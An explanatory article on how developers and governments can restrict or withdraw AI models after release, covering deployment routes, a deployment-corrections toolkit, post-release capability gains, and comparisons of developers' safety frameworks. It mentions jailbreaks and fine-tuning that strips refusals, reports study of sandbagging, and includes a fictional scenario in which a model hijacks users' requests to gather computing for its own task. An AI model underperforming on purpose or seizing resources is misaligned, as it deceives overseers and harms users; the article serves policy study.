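# Withdrawing or restricting AI models after release

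## How AI models are released and what can be done to them afterwards

Withdrawing or restricting an AI model after release means ending or cutting back access to a model that people already use, usually because its developer or a government now considers it too dangerous to leave as it is. They worry mainly that the model could give someone expert help with, for example, making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. Other industries use repairs, sales bans and recalls when a product already on sale turns out to be unsafe. AI developers have rough equivalents, but how well these work depends on how they released the model.

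A model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. To run the model, a computer does arithmetic on a request using the weights and returns an answer. The file can be copied like any other, and anyone with a copy and enough processing power can run the model. So what anyone can do about a released model depends mostly on who holds the weights and who runs the computers.

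### Thresholds, safeguards and if-then commitments

Several large developers publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. These frameworks usually contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger protection. Such a promise is called an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example: if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers can't easily get that help from it.

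The Carnegie example defines the novice as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

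Those two duties correspond to two kinds of safeguard. One kind is meant to keep users from getting dangerous answers. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones), and sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. The other kind is computer security, which protects the weights from theft. Each depends on the other. Users find jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, and the developer can respond by improving the safeguards. But someone who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because a modest amount of further training can undo the refusals.

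Testing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is harder than defining the threshold. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and some laboratory equipment and see whether they produced a weapon, but nobody can run it. Developers instead use easier tasks, such as questions about chemistry and biology, and reason that a model that fails these would also fail to help someone build a weapon. That inference is weak if testers make little effort to draw out the model's abilities, because a model that looks harmless may do much better with different prompts, additional training or access to software tools. The Carnegie Endowment piece concedes that developers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. Some dangerous capabilities will therefore be discovered only after release.

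Once a model has been released, a promise not to deploy it becomes a promise to stop deploying it. Withdrawing a model cuts off people who are already using it, as happened when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026. No users lost access when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, because the company scrapped the model before release over poor results on tests for deception and overreach, according to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026).

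### Four ways a model reaches its users

The simplest way to release a model is through the developer's own service. People use an app or website, and other companies' software sends requests through an application programming interface, or API. The weights stay on machines that the developer operates, so the developer can change the safeguards, close an account or switch the model off for everybody. O'Brien, Ee and Williams noted in *Deployment corrections* (2023) that most large-scale AI use runs on computing clusters owned by cloud companies. If a model runs on one of these clusters, the cloud company can also shut it off.

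Many businesses prefer to buy a model through a cloud company they already deal with, and who operates the model then depends on the arrangement. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells Anthropic's Claude models in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS operates the version in its Bedrock service and limits how much each customer may use. Anthropic operates the other version, Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS handles logins and billing. AWS's *Build AI agents that scale* says that Bedrock processes customers' data inside Amazon's security boundary, while the Anthropic-run service processes it outside. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes Claude models that are hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud but operated by Anthropic.

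A customer who pays Amazon for Claude may therefore be using a model that Anthropic can switch off directly, or one for which Anthropic needs Amazon to act. Amazon's obligation to act is contractual. Anthropic also tells customers that they can run their work on more than one of these platforms and move it to another if one fails. This protects against outages, but it also means that a withdrawal has to reach every platform at about the same time, or some of the traffic will move to a platform that still offers the model.

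Some models run on installations that the customer controls. Sambi (2026), a Google vice president, announced that Google would bring its Gemini models into customers' own data centers, including a version that runs fully disconnected on hardware from Google. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes that version as cut off from both the public internet and Google's cloud, and available in forms ranging from full data-center racks to rugged portable units. Without a connection, Google cannot send a stop command, and it cannot send an improved classifier unless the customer lets the update in.

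A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now also calls the Department of War, illustrates how little control a developer may have over models on classified networks. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. The Pentagon later labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that the government argued, in part, that the company could disrupt a military operation by cutting off access to Claude or sending out a harmful update. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch", that its staff could not log in to disable the models, and that it could supply updates only with the government's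 approval. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court in a later filing that it also could not see what the models were doing once the Pentagon had deployed them.

Anthropic was defending itself against a charge of having too much control, so it had reason to stress how little it had. Still, its account fits the way customer-controlled systems generally work. It reassures a general that nobody outside can turn the model off in the middle of an operation, but the same limit would stop Anthropic from withdrawing a model it had found to be dangerous.

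The last route is to publish the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, alter it or pass it on. The developer can take down its download page, but existing copies keep working, and nobody can switch off all of them. Cloud companies keep some influence, because anyone who wants to run a large model for many users will probably rent machines from one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could help to detect harmful use, identify who is behind it and shut it down, even where the model is open, though they expect tracing to be difficult in some cases. Theft of a hosted model's weights has much the same effect as publication, because the developer no longer controls the stolen copy.

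### A toolkit for models under someone's control

O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote their paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, when most public work on dangerous models dealt with tests before release. They asked what a developer should do when those tests miss something, and proposed five classes of "deployment corrections", ranging from blocking one user to destroying the model.

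| Class of response | Measures in the toolkit |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, end users, or applications built on the model |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Reduce how much text the model can take in at once; reset sessions; stop customers from training their own versions; filter dangerous answers; try to remove a dangerous ability; restrict how far the model can act on its own |
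| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes applications; offer only narrower versions; cut the model off from web browsing and other tools |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market; cut power to its machines; destroy it; bar its return until an independent review approves |

Restrictions limit a model but keep it in use, while shutdown means withdrawing the model or, at the extreme, deleting its weights. Developers need a range of restrictions because switching a model off can break every product built on it, which in some industries could lead to deaths. A developer whose only alternative to shutdown is doing nothing will be tempted to do nothing.

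Developers can combine the measures, and one of the paper's hypothetical cases shows why they might. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. The higher limit makes self-directing AI agents practical for the first time, and journalists discover that opposition forces have used such agents in a campaign to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a pre-approved list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it again some months later. Restoring the limit was enough to address the danger, without any change to the model's weights.

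Some of the tools are weaker than they appear. To enforce a ban on high-stakes uses, a developer must know who its customers are and what they do, which is difficult when those customers provide the model to customers of their own. The usual way to remove a dangerous ability is more training on human feedback, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this mostly steers the model away from dangerous answers without erasing the ability.

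The tools are of little use to a company that starts looking for them during an emergency. The paper therefore sets out a process in four stages, which its authors adapted from the way cybersecurity teams handle break-ins:

- **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, decides which signs will trigger which response, and settles who has the authority to act. It also agrees on fallbacks with customers who cannot do without the service, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.
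- **Monitoring.** It keeps testing the model after release, watches for suspicious requests and answers, collects reports from outside, and sorts real incidents from false alarms.
- **Execution.** It alerts the authorities and other developers where necessary, judges how serious the incident is, applies the correction and moves critical customers to their fallbacks.
- **Follow-up.** It repairs the model and restores service, or decides not to, and then looks into why earlier checks missed the problem.

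In another of their scenarios, a model with internet access starts to hijack other users' requests to get more computing power for a task of its own. By three in the morning, its answers to about 30 percent of requests have nothing to do with the question. The company has set an automatic limit that closes the service to all but a short list of essential customers if users mark more than 3 percent of answers as unsatisfactory. The security team sees the same odd answers going to those customers and by five o'clock concludes that someone is tampering with requests. With the chief executive asleep, the team leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without waiting for permission. The company establishes only afterwards that the model itself was responsible, and it then refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether that model might do the same. A fallback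 model protects customers only if it lacks the fault that forced the withdrawal, and a close relative of the withdrawn model may well have the same fault.

All of this is a proposal, and its scenarios are fictional. The real shutdowns it cited in 2023 were those of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced toxic messages, and Galactica, a Meta model that produced false information. Microsoft pulled Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica after three days, before many people could have come to depend on either. The proposal also raised the concern that companies would act more slowly once a model was deeply integrated into other firms' products, which these two cases could not test.

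O'Brien and colleagues state at the outset that the scheme applies only where the developer "or another upstream party" keeps control over access. They call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-weight models. A developer cannot block a user, cap prompts or filter answers on a machine that belongs to somebody else. Claude on Bedrock meets the condition because Amazon can act even where Anthropic cannot, and O'Brien and colleagues urge developers to bind any partner that holds the weights to carry out these restrictions. Taken literally, the condition also excludes a disconnected installation in a customer's building, even though its weights were never public. The developer knows who has that copy, however, and can ask them to turn it off.

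## How a model is found to be dangerous after release

A developer can restrict or withdraw a model only once it knows something is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues expected problems to arise because tests before release would miss some dangers and because people would keep improving models already in use. A developer may also learn that users can break the model's safeguards, or that someone is already using the model to do harm.

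Of these four routes, only later improvement makes the model, or the system built around it, more capable than it was at release. In the other three, the model already had the ability, and the developer learns something new about the ability, the safeguards or the users. The response depends on the route. If the tests missed something, the model has been dangerous since release, and the developer has to check what people have already done with it. If a new tool caused the problem, the developer of a hosted model may be able to cut off access to that tool.

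### Tests that drew out too little

Testers have to decide how long to let a model work. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a test usually stops after a fixed number of them. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may just have run out of tokens.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on its private hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8 percent of the tasks. An attempt with the full 50 million cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which a criminal could easily afford. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5 percent with 2 million tokens to 30 percent with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

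In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in other fields. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised the token limits, had each model summarize its earlier work so it could keep going, and let it submit many answers. The table shows the average gain over the budget testers normally allow.

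| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
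| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the token budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower budget and reports a gain of about 25 percent on the same tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference, even though the usual budget is small. AISI suggests that more computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. If so, tests with small token budgets are especially likely to underrate hacking ability. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of the hacking tasks that the best current models can complete 80 percent of the time, from about two hours of human work to about 14.

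Testers also make simpler mistakes. Anthropic admitted in an October 2024 policy update (available in Anthropic, 2026) that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, but it thought it was unlikely to have badly underrated its models. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that some models could do this when told to, but AISI had not caught any doing it unprompted.

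Developers try to bring out a model's hidden abilities by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a little extra training on the task in question. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested this method on models trained to perform well only when given a password. The paper points out that even when fine-tuning works, it doesn't measure how much a model would gain from tools or from software built around it.

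### Gains after release

An early estimate of such gains comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. To compare improvements as different as a web browser and a better prompt, they converted each into a "compute-equivalent gain". If a developer trains a model with an amount of computing C, and reaching its enhanced score by training alone would have taken C′, the gain is C′/C.

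One case in the survey was Toolformer, a small model that researchers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computing. On those tests, the enhancement was therefore equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training computing, and the extra training cost about 0.1 percent as much as the original run. Most of the enhancements in the survey were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

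Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. A gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't mean a model is 20 times better trained in general. Their broader point was that many organizations could afford to enhance a leading model, though very few could afford to train one.

Later measurements mostly concern agent software, also called a scaffold or harness, which calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools and tracks its progress. On a public test of software engineering, AISI compared the best agents built by outside developers with the best models running in a very simple agent. The better software helped most in late 2024, when it raised average success by almost 40 percent, and the gap then narrowed. Separately, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the software around one unchanged model and gained nearly 10 percentage points on hacking tasks.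 The improved agent also needed only about 13 percent as many tokens as a basic one to reach a 25 percent success rate. *Proof of Time* (2026) tests how well models judge scientific work, and on one group of its questions, tools raised accuracy from near zero to about two-thirds.

Software can add ability to a model whose weights stay the same. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: a model may be able to carry out every step of a procedure but unable to represent the whole computation that software performs by calling the model repeatedly.

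There is some evidence that agent software now matters less. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that developers now train models to do what the software used to do, such as recovering from a failed step or deciding when a result is good enough. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the narrowing gap in AISI's figures. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the performance developers can reach from a given amount of initial training has stayed stable on most tasks, though not on mathematical reasoning. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually do more with a large token budget than older ones do. Developers may therefore be gaining less from better software and more from letting models use more tokens on each task.

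A model may show a dangerous ability only when it is run with more computing than the testers used. If users could already afford that much computing at release, the testers missed the ability. If it became affordable only when prices fell, the danger grew after release.

### Broken safeguards and real misuse

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test a model both with and without its safeguards. A model with dangerous abilities may be acceptable as a hosted service if it reliably refuses harmful requests. If the refusals turn out to be unreliable, the service is unsafe, even though the model hasn't changed. Tests of the safeguards can't rule out such failures, because nobody can try every jailbreak.

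Developers should expect this kind of discovery. By the time of its trends report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. The effort required varied widely. For two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one and more than seven hours for the other. Warnings may also come from outside, as with the Amazon report on Claude Fable 5.

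Evidence of actual misuse can reveal dangers that no test would have covered, such as a bad interaction between the model and another system. But the developer has to notice the evidence, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company may have more data than it can examine and that skilled attackers may avoid its monitoring. In their fictional case of the destabilized government, AI agents are also stealing secrets about US computer chips, and nobody can tell who is directing them.

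### Rechecking a released model

A single round of testing isn't enough because a model can improve after release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, set two triggers for a full new assessment that applied to existing models as well as new ones.

The first trigger was a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing used in training with improvements in method. A fourfold rise means that a model performs as well on relevant tasks as the earlier one would have if trained with four times the computing. The second trigger was six months passing, during which improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and agent software would have accumulated. Anthropic used a fixed period because it had no good way to measure those improvements. The six-month trigger was probably the one that mattered for a model already on the market, because its main training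 is over.

Once either condition was met, Anthropic had to test a version of the model without its safety training, using the resources a realistic attacker would have. It also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next round of testing. Under the policy, this work should "ideally" take about a month. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it would treat the threshold as crossed.

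The first version of Anthropic's policy set an interval of three months between rounds of testing. Anthropic finished one round three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed tests. Thorough tests catch abilities that rushed tests would miss, but a longer interval gives a released model more time to improve between tests.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Under version 3.4, the company instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly available models, gives test results and describes the models' safeguards. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither requirement for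 a separate analysis covers a public model that somebody else has made more dangerous with new software, so Anthropic can wait until the next regular report to address it.

Other developers' promises about testing vary. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, surveyed 12 published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine covered how often to test, and seven covered drawing out a model's full ability.

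### A worked example

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 50 percent on a test of hacking skill. Its model scores 35 percent at release, outside improvements add 4 points a month, and the developer plans to test it again after six months.

The model starts at 35 percent and gains 4 points a month, so it crosses the 50 percent threshold 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 months after release. The test at six months gives 35 + (6 × 4) = 59 percent. By then the model has been over the threshold for 2.25 months without anyone knowing. If the testing takes another month, the gap grows to 3.25 months.

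Testing every three months would not help in this case, because the model would score 47 percent at the first check and pass, and the next check would still come at six months. But a tester who looked at the trend would see a 12-point rise in three months and expect the model to cross the threshold within weeks. This is why it matters that Anthropic's 2025 policy asked for forecasts.

Davidson and colleagues suggested leaving a safety buffer by acting at a level below the one considered dangerous. In this example, six months of improvement adds 24 points, so a buffer covering all six months would require action at 26 percent. The model would then need stronger safeguards from the day of its release.

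If the first test underestimates the model, the model will spend longer over the line before the recheck. Suppose the test missed 12 points, about the average gain from a larger budget on FrontierMath. The model would really have started at 47 percent, crossed the line in about three weeks, and stayed over it for more than five months before the recheck.

The steady gain of 4 points a month is invented. Real gains can come all at once, when somebody publishes a better agent. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* tried to predict these gains and concluded that the existing data were insufficient.

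### False alarms and the weight of a test score

A model can also reach a test's danger threshold without being dangerous. If the threshold is 50 correct answers out of 100, a model with a true success rate of 47 percent will reach it by chance about three times in ten. A model can reach it by cheating too, so AISI manually reviews the records of its published tests to make sure cheating hasn't inflated the results.

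Generous test conditions can mislead too. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, and in half of their runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised the score by 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. Hackers often get similar feedback because they can see whether an attack has worked, but someone following bad advice about a pathogen may have no quick way to find out that it is wrong.

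Even an accurate score doesn't show that an ordinary person could get the same help past the safeguards, understand it and carry it out. Similarly, a successful jailbreak shows that a model will answer, but AISI notes that this doesn't show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it. Studies of people using models provide stronger evidence. In one AISI study, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. However, writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out.

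Demonstrated harm answers most of these questions, because someone has completed every step, though investigators still have to establish how much the model contributed. But waiting for such proof means waiting until people have been harmed. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic therefore accepted some false alarms. It expected a long period in which it might be unable to rule out a dangerous ability, and chose to apply the stronger safeguards anyway. By February 2026, Anthropic said it had become hard to rule out that a model had reached even its threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

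## What developers' safety frameworks promise

A developer's safety framework should set out the next step for staff when a test shows that a released model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's current policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describe when to reassess the model, but none includes a point at which the company has to withdraw it. Anthropic's policy included such a point until the company removed it in February 2026.

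METR compared 12 developers' frameworks in December 2025 and found that nine had conditions for halting deployment plans and eight had conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had both. Those from Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for deployment, those from Magic and NVIDIA had conditions only for development, and Cohere's had neither.

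METR's nine elements do not include withdrawal after release. METR describes conditions for halting deployment plans as commitments to "stop deploying models" if dangerous abilities emerge before the right safeguards are ready. That description might cover a model already in use, but the word "plans" suggests a launch that hasn't happened yet. METR's count therefore doesn't show how many developers had a plan for withdrawal. METR based Anthropic's entry on version 2.2 of the company's policy, which had an explicit withdrawal step, and listed it alongside frameworks that may have had none.

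METR's extracts from other frameworks vary in firmness. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and nothing could reduce the risk. Amazon promised that its developers would apply "appropriate safeguards" to any model that crossed a threshold, while xAI described procedures that it "may utilize". Amazon's promise could cover a released model, because it doesn't depend on when the model is tested, but Amazon decides what counts as appropriate.

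### Three current frameworks compared

The table compares the three current frameworks on five points that matter once people are using a model: what prompts the company to act, what it must do, how quickly it must act, who decides, and what has to change before a withdrawn model can return. The table also includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which covers more of these points than any current framework. The count in the last column includes only the current frameworks.

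| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 14, 2025; since replaced) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 8, 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 17, 2026) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (undated) | Current texts that specify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger after release | Model needs stronger safeguards that are not ready | Report on all public models every 3 to 6 months | Model reaches an alert threshold; monitoring may also prompt a review | Safety incident, or grounds to doubt that the risk is still acceptable | 3 of 3, but only for a review or response |
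| Required restriction or withdrawal | Interim limits, then withdrawal; deletion if the weights are not secure | None | None | None | 0 of 3 |
| Deadline for acting on the model | None, only "promptly" | None | None | None | 0 of 3 |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, sometimes with the board and a trust | "Appropriate governance function" | Response teams; no final decision-maker named | 1 of 3 |
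| Condition for return | Company can meet the required deployment standard | None | None | None | 0 of 3 |

All three companies have other documents or procedures that may fill some of these gaps. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's AI safety law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the framework covers how the company would respond to a safety incident. OpenAI refers readers to its older Preparedness Framework for more on who approves deployments, and its incident response plan includes procedures for judging an incident's severity. Google DeepMind mentions escalation procedures without describing them. An internal procedure may work well in an emergency, but customers can't plan around it, and outsiders can't check whether the company followed it.

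### Anthropic's withdrawal clause

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, called for a sixfold safety buffer below the next dangerous level. The company dropped the fixed margin in October 2024, explaining in its changelog that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. Without a dependable margin, more depends on what the company does when it finds that a model already in use has passed that level.

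Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model had to meet both the deployment and security standards of the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The deployment standard required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The security standard required protection against theft by most attackers, including criminal groups and terrorists, but not by state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic.

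Section 6.2 applied when a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could first approve interim measures. These had to give the same assurance as the full safeguards but could be quicker or simpler to set up. Anthropic might block some of the model's answers, hand questions in one field to a weaker model, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. If the weights were not secure enough, it might move them to an isolated network. If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed the service least for customers.

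Anthropic promised to "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the capability threshold if interim measures could not reduce the risk enough. It could redeploy the model once it could meet the deployment standard. If it could not secure the weights, it would delete them. Withdrawing the model would not be enough, because a thief could still steal its weights. Anthropic added that these stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary", since interim measures were available.

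Suppose a routine retest had found that a public model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the classifiers for blocking such help were still a month from completion. Anthropic could have sent all biology questions to an older model during that month and kept the new one available for everything else. It would have had to withdraw the new model only if people could still get the dangerous help, for instance by disguising their biology questions. The rule about the replacement also guarded against falling back on a model with the same dangerous ability.

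Anthropic promised to prepare and practice internal procedures for failures of existing safeguards. These were to cover severe jailbreaks and, in emergencies it could not handle otherwise, restrictions on access. To meet the deployment standard, it had to show that it could find and fix jailbreaks fast enough to keep them from adding meaningfully to the danger. It also had to document how its models would meet the standard on a partner's platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock, and reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

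Even so, the clause gave Anthropic a lot of discretion. "Promptly" could mean hours or weeks, and interim measures could stay in place until the full safeguards were ready, however long that took. The same two executives decided whether the interim measures were good enough, although they had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission. The clause also covered only ASL-3. Anthropic expected models that could substantially help a state weapons program to need ASL-4 safeguards, but it had not yet written those standards and had no similar clause for a released model that turned out to need them.

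### What the 2026 rewrite changed

The contents page of version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the February 2026 rewrite, has no section on restricting deployment. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026, contains no instruction to withdraw a released model, replace it with a weaker one or delete its weights.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In its own plan, it firmly commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It had already introduced those protections in May 2025, so the situation that section 6.2 addressed had largely passed for this danger. Anthropic warns that it can't guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting, and it does not commit to any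 particular response if the protections stop working.

The firmest promises to slow down apply to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models. These could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or would come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that probably owed much to automated research. If Anthropic had such a model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon, it would delay development and deployment until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. It would also delay if all its relevant competitors had strong protections and its own were weaker. Both promises depend on what other companies are doing, and "delay" does not naturally describe withdrawing a model that people already use.

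For other situations, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Pausing deployment could include withdrawal, but Anthropic could strongly consider it and still decide against it. Anthropic made this discretion explicit in version 3.1, in April 2026, after readers pointed out unclear wording in version 3.0. It described the change as minor. Any company can stop selling its own product, so the sentence gives outsiders very little to hold Anthropic to.

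None of the changes Anthropic has logged since then adds a withdrawal step. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Claude Fable 5 went out of service in June 2026, while version 3.3 was in force. Anthropic listed five changes when it issued version 3.4 the following month. Most were about its Risk Reports, and none dealt with withdrawing models already in use.

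Those regular reports are the main improvement in the rewrite. Anthropic must now explain in each one whether its models' benefits justify their risks. It must also track and report noteworthy departures from safeguards it described earlier. At least 200 employees receive the full text. If a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need, at least one outside reviewer must see a fuller version, and Anthropic must ask that reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The Trust can request a review in other cases.

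The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on deployment. They need the board and the Trust to approve the report if a major part of their case is that other companies' models already pose similar risks. More people therefore have a chance to notice that a public model has become too dangerous and to object. But version 3.4 omits version 2.2's statement of what Anthropic would do if it could not reduce the danger in any other way.

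### Anthropic's reasons and the objections to them

Anthropic describes the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to the public depends on what every leading developer does. If one pauses development to build better safeguards while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections may determine how fast the field moves, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

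Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, gave a more personal defense in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He argued that the old commitments had become impossible to keep without unreasonable sacrifices. The next level of safeguards would have required protecting the weights from state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that their models would need that protection within two years. He saw no plausible way to provide it in that time except pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with much the same effect, such as offering models only in very limited settings. He did not think Anthropic should do either alone.

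Karnofsky also expects companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone", where they can't show that a model is safe and can't persuade anyone else that it is dangerous. A company that stopped on its own during that period might seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic, for example, introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much work that included a well-funded controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

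Both arguments are stronger against a pause in development than against withdrawing a single model. A developer that replaces one model with an older one loses revenue and annoys customers, but it can keep training the next. Under Anthropic's old policy, however, failing to meet the security standard also barred the company from training models at least as capable as the one it could not protect. Anthropic could have dropped that restriction and kept the clause on withdrawal.

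Critics of the change worry that a company will do the wrong thing when the right decision becomes expensive, and that vague policies make it easier to justify doing so. Karnofsky sets out this view and calls it "fair as far as it goes". He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned in the text that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. The critics' point is especially good for released models, because a firm decision is most expensive once customers have built products on a model.

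### Firm before release, flexible afterwards

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both use much firmer language about launching a model than about keeping it available. Google DeepMind's strongest promise covers models that reach one of its capability thresholds. It will release such a model only after an internal body has judged that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. For the most serious thresholds, that body also needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough.

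Google DeepMind writes that its risk assessments, safety cases and safeguards "may be updated" after release in light of monitoring and incidents. If a safety case changes materially, staff will send it back for review. The company also sets alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, the company will assess how close the model is to the dangerous level and draw up a response plan. Most plans would involve safeguards, such as patching jailbreaks, moderating accounts and verifying users. If the model still seems far from the dangerous level, the company may instead move the alert threshold.

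Google DeepMind's framework arguably implies a duty to withdraw a model that becomes too risky. The company applies its process "both before and after deployment", and a model that has crossed a threshold may be deployed further only if the remaining risk is acceptable. If a review found that the risk had become too high, continued service would seem to break this rule. But Google DeepMind never draws that conclusion, and it carries out the whole process "as appropriate". It may also consider what other companies' models can already do. A customer could not tell from the text whether to expect a patch, a restriction or a shutdown.

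The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several parts of the April 2026 update but calls its governance section thin and criticizes the company's continued reliance on internal judgment. Decisions about a released model would rest almost entirely on that judgment. Google DeepMind says it will "aim to share" information with governments if a model at one of its most serious thresholds poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Sharing that information is useful, but it would not itself remove anyone's access to the model.

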